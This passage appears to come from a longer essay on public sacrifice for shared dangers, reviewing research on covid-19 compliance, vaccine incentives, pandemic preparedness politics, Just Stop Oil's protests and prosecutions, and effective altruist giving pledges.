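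Morrison argued in Gavi's *How deliberately infecting volunteers with COVID-19 could help accelerate vaccine development* (2020) that the first vaccines are rarely the best, and that the world would need several. By late 2020 this was a better argument than the original one. Once most people have some immunity, ordinary trials of new vaccines are difficult to run, because few participants fall ill and it is hard to justify leaving anyone unvaccinated.

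### What came afterwards

The London trial produced knowledge about the disease instead of a vaccine. It showed that the virus was detectable in the throat about 40 hours after exposure, and that rapid home tests detected every infection, though a day or two later than laboratory tests. It also found brief infections that disappeared without symptoms or antibodies. *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, a 2025 meeting report, calls this unexpected.

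Researchers have since run more covid-19 challenge studies. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) describes an Oxford trial that exposed people who already had antibodies. A newer study led by Imperial College London has recruited people aged up to 50, who spend up to 13 days in quarantine and are paid up to £3,935. According to the Jenner Institute at Oxford, this study is laying the groundwork for vaccines that act in the airways, which might do more to prevent transmission.

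1Day Sooner now also recruits for trials of other diseases, and has campaigned on pandemic preparedness and on access to vaccines in poorer countries. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended a $2 million grant to support it, saying it hoped to speed up vaccines for neglected diseases. A 1Day Sooner staff member took part in a challenge trial for Shigella, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Christopher Chiu, who led the London trial, described its design to dengue researchers planning their own challenge studies, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (2026).

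## Distancing, vaccination and the campaign for pandemic preparedness

During the Covid-19 pandemic, billions of people tried to avoid the virus. They stopped seeing friends and relatives, closed businesses and missed funerals. This is the largest recent case of ordinary people making sacrifices in response to a shared danger. Researchers tracked their behaviour with repeated surveys and phone data, so there is unusually good evidence on how long people kept making them.

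It is harder to say how much of this was sacrifice, because most people probably stayed at home partly to protect others, partly to avoid illness and partly to obey the law.

### Whether compliance wore off

In March 2020, senior British government scientists gave "behavioural fatigue" as a reason to delay a strict lockdown. They expected people to tire of the rules and wanted to impose them when they would matter most. Many behavioural scientists objected that the evidence for such fatigue was only anecdotal.

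Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, used 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and phone-location data from 124 to test whether people tired of restrictions over time. They compared each country's behaviour with its behaviour in the first 30 days of restrictions, adjusting for how strict the rules were at each point. Without that adjustment, a government relaxing its rules would look the same as a public growing tired of them.

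After five to six months, people's reported avoidance of gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points on a five-point scale. By seven to eight months it had partly recovered, to 0.54 points below the starting level. Visits to shops and places of recreation correspondingly rose and then dipped. Mask wearing rose throughout and ended almost a point higher. Petherick and colleagues point out that wearing a mask is a small burden and becomes a habit, whereas the burden of not seeing people can build up over time.

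Distancing fell and then rebounded, which declining willpower alone would not explain. The rebound suggests that people were also responding to circumstances, though adjusting for trends in deaths did not fully explain it.

Averages can also hide a minority whose compliance falls sharply. Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt (2022), in *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines*, followed 50,851 British adults from April 2020 to February 2021, repeatedly asking them to rate their compliance with the recommendations from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much so"). About a third stayed near the top of the scale throughout. Just over half slipped during the summer and returned to roughly their old level in the second wave. The remaining 14.6 per cent dropped sharply and never fully recovered, though they were still at about 5 in February 2021.

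These figures probably overstate how well people complied, because participants had chosen to join a long study about covid-19, those who complied more were more likely to stay in it, and nobody checked their answers. But a Dutch study of 20,475 people, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, also found mostly stable behaviour between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for the measures changed more than behaviour did, broadly rising and falling with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules.

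Some people still grew tired of the measures. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, based on surveys in Denmark and Germany, found that people with more fatigue reported following the measures less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, inducing fatigue lowered their intention to comply. The length of the measures may matter more than their severity. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes German experiments in which a longer lockdown reduced acceptance much more than a more extensive one did. This is a problem for campaigns against existential risks, which may last for decades.

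### Law, fear and concern for others

Early in the pandemic, Americans stayed away from businesses mostly by choice rather than because of legal orders. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data to compare visits to businesses in neighbouring places with different rules. Visits fell by about 60 per cent in the spring of 2020, and Goolsbee and Syverson attributed only 7 percentage points of that to legal restrictions. Orders may still have mattered in other ways, for example by warning people in neighbouring places that the danger was serious.

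Much of this voluntary change was self-protection. In terms of Olson's inequality, avoiding a crowded bar directly lowers a person's own chance of catching covid-19, whereas signing a petition against nuclear war has a minute effect on their own safety. For an elderly person, this benefit alone could justify months at home, but a healthy 20-year-old had much less to gain.

The British survey is consistent with mixed motives. People whose compliance fell and stayed low tended to be younger and healthier, so they had less to fear, but they also scored lower on empathy. *Testing persuasive messaging to encourage COVID-19 risk reduction* cites a survey in North America and Europe in which more than 80 per cent of respondents said they kept their distance to protect both themselves and others. These answers are hard to take at face value, because few people would admit to thinking only of themselves.

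### Appeals to protect yourself or other people

Campaigners could test whether it was more useful to appeal to people's wish to protect themselves or their wish to protect others. Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021), in *Don't get it or don't spread it*, showed Americans a short text and a flier about covid-19. One version called the virus a serious threat "to you", another a threat "to your community", and a third mentioned both. People then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they intended to take precautions such as washing their hands more, not hugging people and staying at home.

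In the first study, on 14 March 2020, people who saw no message scored 76.4 on average, compared with 79.2 for those who saw the personal message, 79.8 for the combined message and 81.9 for the community message. Only the community message's effect remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When Jordan and colleagues added a second study two days later, scores were 2.6 points higher with the community message than with the personal one, a small effect of 0.16 standard deviations.

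By late April, when hundreds of thousands of Americans had been infected, prosocial appeals no longer had an advantage over self-interested ones. Among 3,985 people, each message raised intentions to take precautions by 3.0 to 3.6 points, and the messages did not differ meaningfully. *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention*, a replication in Japan, also found that the two appeals worked equally well.

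The evidence therefore better supports the conclusion that appeals to self-interest had no advantage, even though the disease could kill the reader, than the conclusion that appeals to altruism work best. Jordan and colleagues also found that people's intentions were more closely related to how dangerous they thought the virus was to society than to how dangerous they thought it was to themselves. Among 1,522 participants with records from money-sharing games played years earlier, those who had shared more with strangers intended to take slightly more precautions. Both findings are correlations, and the second is very weak.

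All of these results concern what people said they would do moments after reading a message. The messages had no robust effect even on stated intentions to avoid particular places, such as restaurants and gyms. Jordan and colleagues measured actual behaviour only once, in December 2020, when a covid-19 newsletter with 152,556 subscribers carried a link to contact-tracing apps, which warn users who have been near an infected person. Of the people who opened the email, 6.3 per cent clicked the link after an appeal to protect themselves, 6.6 per cent after an appeal to protect others and 7.3 per cent after an appeal to do both.

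The newsletter's staff had divided subscribers by surname and sent each group its appeal on a different day, so the gap of one percentage point may have had other causes. The low click rates in both groups are more informative than the gap. More than nine in ten of those who opened the email did not click on a free app, whichever reason the email gave, although some may have already had the app or lived in a state without one.

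### Paying people $24 to be vaccinated

*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports a Swedish trial that measured intentions and behaviour in the same people. The researchers recruited 8,286 adults aged 18 to 49 just as vaccines became available to their age group. They offered one randomly chosen group 200 kronor, about $24, for getting a first dose within 30 days. Other groups did short exercises, or "nudges", meant to persuade them without money. The researchers then used national records to check who had been vaccinated.

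In the control group, 83.2 per cent said they would get vaccinated within 30 days, but only 71.6 per cent did. The table shows how far each approach changed these two figures, in percentage points, after statistical adjustment:

| What participants received | Change in intention | Change in actual vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| An offer of $24 | +3.7 | +4.2 |
| A request to list four people who would benefit from their vaccination | +2.2 | +1.4 (not significant) |
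| A request to write arguments that would persuade someone else | +2.7 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Any of the three nudges, including a quiz about vaccines | +1.8 | +1.2 (not significant) |

Of the three nudges, the list of four people is the closest to Jordan's community message. It may have had a small effect on vaccination that the trial could not detect, but the payment clearly had a larger effect than the three nudges combined. If the trial had measured only intentions, the arguments exercise would have seemed nearly as effective as the payment.

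The payment is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, and a small one was enough because getting vaccinated was only a small burden. In the control group, at least two in five of the people still unvaccinated after 30 days had said they would get vaccinated, so they had not refused on principle. A few dollars may have prompted people like them to book this week instead of next month, although the difference between the groups lasted for at least 50 days. The result does not show that money would work as well for a larger sacrifice, such as losing a job.

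The payment was also more expensive than it looks, because it went to everyone who was vaccinated, including those who would have been vaccinated anyway. Among 1,000 people like those in the trial, a government would pay about 758 people a total of $18,200 to gain 42 extra vaccinations, or roughly $430 per extra vaccination. Campos-Mercade and colleagues think this was probably still worthwhile, partly because money paid to citizens is not lost to society.

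Critics feared that paying people would suggest the vaccine was dangerous, or turn a civic duty into a transaction that people would not repeat for free. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, a follow-up with participants from the same trial, found no such harm in records of the unpaid second dose or in participants' answers about their health behaviour and morals. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a review of wider research, also found little evidence that payments undermine vaccination.

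A German experiment suggested that payments would have to be much larger. Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022), in *Payments and freedoms*, asked 782 unvaccinated people in April 2021 whether they would accept a vaccine for various sums up to €10,000. Only payments of €3,250 or more made a significant difference. The results may differ from the Swedish ones because the Germans were answering a hypothetical question, and €20 may look trivial to someone who is also considering €10,000, while the Swedes had one real offer. The German sample may also have included a larger share of people who were firmly opposed to vaccination.

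### When the people who made the rules broke them

On 22 May 2020, British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior aide, had broken lockdown rules by travelling about 420 km to his family's estate with his child and his wife, who had suspected covid-19. He kept his job, although Scotland's chief medical officer had resigned the month before after visiting her second home.

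Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020), in *The Cummings effect*, used more than 220,000 survey results from the weeks around the story, according to PoliticsHome. The results came from the same British panel that later showed compliance holding up. Between 21 and 25 May, people's confidence in the government fell by about 0.4 points on the survey's scale in England, The Sunday Post reports. There was no comparable drop in Scotland and Wales, where the survey asked people about their own devolved governments. Adherence to the rules was already declining everywhere, but afterwards it declined faster in England.

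The evidence that the affair reduced confidence is stronger than the evidence that it changed behaviour. England had begun to ease its lockdown earlier in May while Scotland and Wales had largely kept theirs, so people in England had another reason to relax. One expert suggested to the Science Media Centre that trust in England was already lower and that the affair may have been a "last straw". Most of the panel reported high compliance again the following winter, so any effect on behaviour was either small or temporary for most people.

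There are good reasons to expect some effect when a leader breaks the rules. Conditional cooperators in laboratory games give less when they see others hold back, and a leader's behaviour is especially visible. Leaders also know more than the public about how dangerous the virus is, so people may infer from the breach that the rules were never really necessary. This is a costly signal in reverse, in which someone declines to make a sacrifice and others conclude that the warnings were insincere.

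People who had made sacrifices felt cheated. In *Public opinion about the UK government during COVID-19*, one survey respondent wrote that those who had obeyed "not only the letter but also the intention of the rules" were treated differently from people with influence. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* found that falls in trust in England coincided with scandals and with decisions that went against scientific advice. Trust recovered when cases fell and vaccination went well.

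Weinberg (2022), in *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic*, surveyed British people at the start of the pandemic and again 20 months later. Their trust in politicians had fallen, and this was linked to how far they complied with compulsory and voluntary measures. Causation could run in either direction, since someone who dislikes wearing a mask may come to distrust the people who recommend it.

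Trust between citizens seems to matter as well as trust in leaders. Petherick and colleagues found that distancing declined less in countries where more people say that others can be trusted. Conditional cooperators have more reason to stay at home when they believe their neighbours are doing the same.

### Why voters did not demand preparation

Research on earlier disasters gave little reason to expect that the public, even after giving up so much, would insist that governments prepare for the next pandemic. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness beforehand. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

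A president who moved $1 million from relief to preparedness would save the country about $15 million but could expect to lose votes. Relief goes to identifiable people, who know they received it and can thank someone. Preparedness is a public good, and if it works there is nothing to see, as with the year-2000 computer repairs. Its benefits may also arrive after the politician who funded it has left office.

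Living through a disaster does not reliably make people more willing to support spending on preparedness. Americans in fire-prone parts of northern California and on hurricane coasts were no more willing than others to support it. Covid-19 affected far more people than any hurricane, but this result makes it less surprising that the experience of the pandemic alone did not create a constituency for prevention.

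Voters may be less short-sighted than their votes suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparedness. People may favour preparedness when someone raises the subject, yet not know which politicians supported it when they come to vote. If so, campaigners need to publicise politicians' records on prevention more than they need to persuade the public of its value.

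Other features of Covid-19 also made it harder to recruit people to the campaign for preparedness. People had made sacrifices to end an emergency, so when it ended they could reasonably feel that they had finished. Much of what they did was also to protect themselves, and that motive gives people no reason to lobby for a vaccine stockpile that might be needed in 30 years. The restrictions had also become politically divisive, so a politician who talked about future pandemics risked reopening arguments about Covid-19.

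### A billionaire's lobby and the bereaved

Gabe Bankman-Fried ran Guarding Against Pandemics, an American lobbying group, largely with money from his brother Sam, a cryptocurrency billionaire. While memories of the COVID-19 pandemic were fresh, the group asked Congress for $30 billion for prevention, the sum that President Biden had proposed in 2021. Congress reduced the amount in later drafts of the bill, which stalled in the Senate, and the smaller law that replaced it in 2022 contained no such fund. That November, Sam Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed, and he was later convicted of fraud.

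In Oliver and Marwell's terms, one rich donor was the critical mass. The group needed no sacrifice from the public, so it could start quickly. But it also had few supporters who could punish a senator for dropping the funding, and nobody to keep it going when its main donor was disgraced.

Bereaved families had much less money but a stronger claim to be heard. In Britain, Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice asked for a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, and the government announced one in May 2021. By then, volunteers had painted about 150,000 hearts, one for each recorded death, on a wall facing Parliament. The inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and recommended regular national exercises. The government held a large exercise in autumn 2025.

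The families were not solely responsible for the inquiry, since opposition parties and doctors had also demanded one, and the prime minister had accepted in 2020 that there would be one eventually. But they had a shared identity, a grievance and a government to blame, which surveys of protesters suggest are useful for mobilising people.

American groups won less. Marked by Covid asked for a national day of remembrance, and many families wanted an independent commission like the one on the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In December 2022 Congress passed a pandemic law that created a White House preparedness office but not the commission. The office lost its staff in 2025 under President Trump, who also took the United States out of the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026.

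### An agreement that no country can sign yet

The main international result of the pandemic is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. It is an assurance contract among governments, because it will take effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. Governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which will set the rules for exchanging samples of dangerous microbes and the vaccines that companies develop from them.

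According to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* (2026), richer countries want pathogen samples and genetic data quickly, but have resisted making companies sign enforceable contracts in return. Poorer countries want such contracts because without them they would be handing over the data with no guarantee of receiving any vaccine. They also want set shares of vaccines and treatments during emergencies, licences to produce them, and payments from companies that profit.

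The poorer countries are behaving like conditional cooperators who have already seen others fail to cooperate. During covid-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply. They can easily promise to do better next time, but the promise would be hard to keep in an emergency, when each government's own voters will want the first doses.

The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and WHO member states gave them up to another year, according to a statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Further rounds followed in July and September. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported that governments still intended to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 meeting of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body. Ratification would then depend on national governments,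 few of which face pressure from voters to ratify quickly.

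## Climate change: what the public would pay and what Just Stop Oil's members paid

Most people in the world say they would give money to limit climate change, but they expect most of their compatriots to refuse. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre et al., 2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Interviewers asked respondents whether they would contribute 1 per cent of their household income every month "to fight global warming". Sixty-nine per cent said yes, and another 6 per cent said they would give less. The proportion saying yes ranged from 30 to 93 per cent between countries, and averaged 62 per cent in the richest fifth of countries and 78 per cent in the poorest fifth.

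The interviewers also asked people to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would agree to give 1 per cent. The average guess was 43, and Our World in Data notes that people underestimated the true figure in every country.

This gap matters if people are more willing to pay when they think others will, because some may refuse in the mistaken belief that most others won't. In the survey, people were 0.46 percentage points more likely to say they would contribute for each extra percentage point in their guess of how many others would. If higher guesses made people more willing, correcting the average error of 26 points would raise the share willing to contribute by about 12 points, to roughly 81 per cent. But people may assume that others think as they do, in which case telling them the true figure would change much less. It could even reduce participation, since students in Hong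 Kong were, if anything, less likely to join the march when they learned that more people were going.

### What a yes is worth

Survey respondents did not have to pay anything when they said yes. In a separate American sample, people who said they would contribute 1 per cent gave 43 per cent more real money to a climate charity than people who said they would not. The answers therefore predict behaviour to some extent, but the two groups differed less than their answers suggest, because those who said no still gave about 70 cents for every dollar given by those who said yes.

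Votes on carbon taxes and fuel prices are a harder test, because the cost is definite and opponents can campaign against it. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 by 59 per cent to 41, and a carbon fee in 2018 by 57 to 43. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised charges on motor fuel and flights. France cancelled a fuel tax rise after the "yellow vest" protests of late 2018.

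Conditional cooperation does not easily explain these defeats. A tax makes everyone in the country pay, so a voter who fears being the only contributor should prefer it to a voluntary donation. Many voters may have thought the burden unfair, distrusted the government to spend the money well, or doubted that other countries would do their part. The survey question mentioned none of these concerns and did not specify who would collect the money or what they would do with it.

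Voters sometimes support climate policy, though. In 2024 about 62 per cent of voters in Washington State chose to keep a law that makes large polluters buy permits. The law was already in force, and its revenue was paying for projects that people could see.

### Recruiting people to be arrested

Just Stop Oil asked a small number of people in Britain to make a far greater sacrifice than giving up 1 per cent of their income. e-mc2.gr's *What next for climate activism* (2025) describes how Hannah Hunt announced the campaign outside Downing Street on 14 February 2022. The campaign demanded that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Members first blocked oil terminals that April, and later sat in roads, interrupted sports events and threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*.

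Just Stop Oil recruited at public talks and on video calls, and trained newcomers in non-violence before they took action. Several organisers had already been active in Extinction Rebellion, a larger climate movement that Roger Hallam had helped to found, or in Insulate Britain, which had blocked motorways in 2021. McAdam found similar earlier involvement in activism among the Freedom Summer volunteers.

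A small group could also give each recruit a visible part in the result. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, counted mentions in the British press and found that Just Stop Oil got more coverage than Extinction Rebellion in April 2023, even though Extinction Rebellion held a London march that month at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. One more person willing to climb a motorway gantry might keep the road closed for another hour, whereas one more marcher would not have changed the march's coverage. If the aim was publicity, each member's p in Olson's inequality was therefore fairly large, though this doesn't establish that the publicity lowered the danger.

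From 7 to 10 November 2022, protesters climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and police arrested 45 people. Five organisers had spoken on a video call to recruit climbers. A reporter from The Sun joined the call under cover, and the recording became evidence at the organisers' trial.

### Prison for planning a blockade

In July 2024 a judge sentenced Hallam to five years in prison and the other four organisers to four years each. They had planned the protest and recruited for it, while other people did the climbing. The Court of Appeal's *R v Hallam and Others Press Summary* (2025) covers their appeals and those of 11 other members:

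| Protest in 2022 | People appealing | Original sentences | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the M25 protest | 5 | 4 to 5 years | 2½ to 4 years |
| Climbing the M25 gantries | 5 | 20 to 24 months | One cut from 20 to 18 months |
| Occupying tunnels near an oil terminal | 4 | 15 to 36 months | Unchanged |
| Throwing soup at *Sunflowers* | 2 | 20 and 24 months | Unchanged |

The appeal in March 2025 reduced the organisers' combined sentences from 21 years to 15. Ni Chearnaigh (2026), a barrister, explains that a conscientious motive can reduce an offender's culpability, but it counts for less the more disproportionate the offence is. The original judge had wrongly disregarded this motive when sentencing the organisers. The UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2025 (*R v Hallam and others*, 2025).

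Even the reduced terms were much longer than the week or two that women from Greenham Common often spent in prison. The people who recruited others also received the heaviest penalties. Movements depend on a few instigators to start, so punishing them most heavily may deter a campaign more than giving every participant the same sentence.

Nobody who joined Just Stop Oil in 2022 could have known how severely they would be punished. Juries reached different verdicts even on the same protest. Garden Court Chambers' *Six Just Stop Oil protestors found not guilty* describes a second trial over the M25 action that ended with six acquittals. Mortimer's *Outside the system* (2025) reports that when the group announced the end of its street protests in March 2025, seven members were serving sentences, eight were in prison awaiting trial or sentence, and 16 more were due to be sentenced. Police had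 made thousands of arrests over three years.

### Costs outside the courtroom

Drivers and passers-by spat at activists, assaulted them and ran them over, according to *Just Stop Oil ends direct action*. Evidence about members' health and careers consists mainly of individual cases. In 2024 a tribunal suspended Sarah Benn, a family doctor, from practice for five months after she went to prison for breaking a court order at an oil terminal. Gaie Delap, a retired teacher in her seventies who had climbed a gantry, went back to prison that December because the authorities could not find an electronic tag to fit her. These cases don't show how often such things happen to members, and they may be unrepresentative, since newspapers are more likely to report that an elderly member was imprisoned than that another member lost a job offer.

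Later protesters may also suffer for Just Stop Oil's actions, because Conservative ministers cited the group when they gave the police and courts more powers over protest. Berglund and colleagues report that police used the new laws mainly against Just Stop Oil. The shift towards restricting protest had begun earlier, however. In February 2022, before most people had heard of the group, 63 per cent of the public supported making tactics such as road-blocking criminal offences.

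How severely the public wants protesters punished depends on which protesters it has in mind. In a 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues, only 29 per cent chose prison for non-violent but disruptive protest such as blocking a road, while 39 per cent preferred a minor punishment or none. But in a different survey in 2024, a majority approved of the sentences that Just Stop Oil members had received. A campaign that makes itself disliked may therefore expose its members to harsher punishment.

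### A disliked group and its moderate neighbours

Just Stop Oil was disliked. Berglund and colleagues found that 16 per cent of the public viewed it favourably. The figure was 33 per cent among Labour voters and 4 per cent among Conservatives. Its supporters argued that this did not matter if people came to prefer a more moderate group with similar aims, which is called a positive radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that moderate groups' income grew as radicals became more prominent. Waging Nonviolence (2022) applied this history to Just Stop Oil.

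Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the effect in Britain using a survey of 1,415 people, questioned before and after the M25 blockade. Ozden and Ostarek (2023), in *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*, set out the hypothesis and chose Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, as the moderate group. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil during the week also came to support and identify with Friends of the Earth more.

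Surveying the same people twice is better than comparing two separate samples, because it shows whose views changed. But the whole country could see the blockade on the news, so there was no unexposed group. Someone who began following climate news that week might have become more aware of Just Stop Oil and warmer towards Friends of the Earth without the first change causing the second. Berglund and colleagues say that surveys around real events provide very little support for a radical flank effect.

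In experiments, researchers deal with that problem by choosing at random who learns about a protest. The largest, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, used a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Some learned about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, while a control group learned about none of these. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were larger for more extreme actions. There was no sign that people became more favourable towards a moderate group.

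In two smaller studies, Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain to react to descriptions of either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). The disruptive tactics made the activists look worse, but the studies found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.

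### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because they measured different things. *Do Words Matter* (2026) points out that comparing factions within a movement, as research on radical flanks does, is different from asking whether people support the radicals. A person can dislike someone who blocks a motorway, think better of a charity that doesn't, and not change their opinion of carbon taxes.

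Sample size may explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. If disruption slightly reduces support for climate policy, a study of 8,001 people could detect the fall while studies of 178 and 511 missed it. The lack of evidence of harm in the smaller studies therefore doesn't rule out a little harm. The kind of protest matters too, because the French experiment included damage to infrastructure, whereas the M25 protesters stopped traffic.

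Experiments also leave out the effect of publicity, which is most of the purpose of disruption. Activists choose disruption because they think a peaceful march will get no attention, but everyone in an experiment has to read about the protest, even if it is a quiet march that no newspaper would have covered. The comparison therefore shows only how people react once they are paying attention. Surveys around real events include the effect of publicity, but with them it is much harder to tell what caused a change.

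Ostarek and colleagues found that a radical flank benefited moderates, but the French researchers looked for this benefit and did not find it. Many people in Britain already knew Friends of the Earth, which may have made it easy to prefer. A cause without an established moderate group would have less to gain from a radical flank, and people who blockade AI companies' offices may be in that position.

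The publicity did little to explain Just Stop Oil's demand. When Berglund and colleagues questioned 250 people in July 2023, 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say fairly accurately that it opposed new fossil fuel production. Many newspapers focused more on the disruption. In a little over two years, 1,353 articles mentioning the group also used the word "eco-zealots".

### Did Just Stop Oil stop new licences?

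Just Stop Oil announced the end of its street protests in a statement published in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025). The group said its first demand "is now government policy", called itself one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history, and claimed to have kept more than 4.4 billion barrels of oil in the ground.

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto not to issue licences to explore new oil and gas fields. It won the election and had issued none by October 2026, according to Full Fact's *Has the government issued new licences to explore new oil and gas* (2025). The following month the government introduced a bill to make the ban law. NS Energy's *UK government to ban new North Sea oil and gas licences* explains that the bill would remove the regulator's power to grant licences, so a future government would need a parliamentary majority to restore it.

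The timing gives Just Stop Oil some claim to credit. Labour confirmed the pledge in spring 2023, a year after the protests began, according to *Just Stop Oil wins its core demand* by Climate Emergency Fund, one of the group's funders. Press articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a surge in coverage of the group. Berglund and colleagues think this was probably more than coincidence.

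But the idea was not new. Oil Change International traces campaigning against North Sea extraction to a report in 2019, and in 2021 the International Energy Agency published a route to net zero emissions that needed no new oil and gas fields. Labour politicians who wanted such a policy could already cite respectable authorities.

The group also did not lead Labour to its pledge by winning over the public. More people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it in May 2023, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. Support had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift mainly to Conservative voters responding to the government's argument that Britain needed the energy. The protests also gave Labour's opponents a way to attack the pledge, and one minister called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Labour's leaders kept the policy while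 calling the group "pathetic".

Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether the parties would have taken different positions without the protests. The group's most likely contribution was forcing politicians to take a side on licences. Labour might well have made the same promise anyway, but a promise is harder to drop quietly after a national argument about it.

The group's other claims are weaker. It said the courts had ruled new licences unlawful, but in January 2025 a Scottish court overturned approval to develop Rosebank, an oilfield that already had a licence. The court did so because the environmental assessment had not properly counted the emissions from burning the fuel. Environmental campaigners won the ruling through a legal challenge rather than by blocking roads.

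The 4.4 billion barrels are hard to reconcile with evidence that officials from the licensing regulator gave Parliament in late 2026. UA.News' *UK Parliament receives bill to ban new North Sea licenses* reports that most of the oil and gas that companies still expect to extract lies in areas with existing licences. The bill would also let companies drill next to those areas if they connect the wells to existing equipment. In October 2026 the government approved production at Jackdaw, a gas field licensed before Labour took office. The energy secretary said she was still "resolute in ending new licences", according to LBC's *Government approves drilling in Jackdaw gas field*.

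## Effective altruism: giving up income and careers on a moral argument

Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The movement took shape in Oxford around 2009, when it mainly asked people to give more to charities that fight poverty and disease. Many members have since decided that lowering the risk of human extinction would do even more good. Just Stop Oil could offer recruits a government to be angry with and a part in protests that millions would see on the news, while effective altruists have relied much more on an argument that people can accept on their own.

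### Eight expected lives

Suppose an act lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, it saves eight lives in expectation (the average over everything that might happen), before counting anyone not yet born. The act almost always makes no difference, but very rarely it saves everyone.

Suppose an act lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a billion. A self-interested person who values their own survival at $1 million should pay at most a tenth of a cent for it. An impartial person, who gives every life equal weight, multiplies the same probability, p in Olson's formula, by eight billion lives instead of one. If N people share the work of averting a danger, each person's effect on the risk is roughly 1/N. If survival is worth B to each person, one person's contribution is worth about B/N to themselves and N × B/N, or B, to everyone together. A larger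 population therefore weakens the selfish case for contributing but not the impartial one.

Counting future generations makes the expected number of lives saved much larger. If survival would allow another trillion people to live, the same act saves 1,000 more lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this step assumes that the expected future population is enormous, that future lives will be good on average, and that a future with more good lives is better. People particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future call themselves longtermists, though not all of them accept these assumptions.

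According to Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*, giving about $200 a month to the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends could save a life every two years, or one life per $4,800. Spending $4,800 on preventing extinction would save as many people now alive, in expectation, if it lowered the risk by one in eight billion. Researchers can test malaria nets in trials, but no trial could detect a change in extinction risk that small. The donation might even raise the risk, for example by funding safety research that speeds up the development of dangerous AI.

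Anyone who follows the calculation strictly has to accept that they will almost certainly achieve nothing, and effective altruists are divided about gambling on this scale. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that respondents were on average fairly comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a large effect, but neutral about being "roughly risk-neutral" if this made it more likely that they would have no impact at all.

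### Ten per cent of income

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income until they retire to the charities they believe are most effective. By August 2026, 11,153 people had taken this pledge. Another 1,603 had taken a trial pledge, which lasts from six months to five years and lets them choose the percentage. Only 22 had promised to give away everything above a fixed allowance.

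New 10 per cent pledges fell from about 1,200 a year in 2020–22 to about 600 in 2023, then recovered to about 900 in 2024. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports about 1,100 for 2025 and sets a target of roughly 1,500 for 2026.

Many people seem to stop. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59 per cent of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year, but only about 30 per cent did so five years after pledging. Whitfield fitted this curve to the records, where t is the number of years since the pledge:

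share recording = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

It gives a figure of 44 per cent after one year and 36 per cent after two, levelling off at just under 28 per cent. Those who kept recording gave about $8,500 a year.

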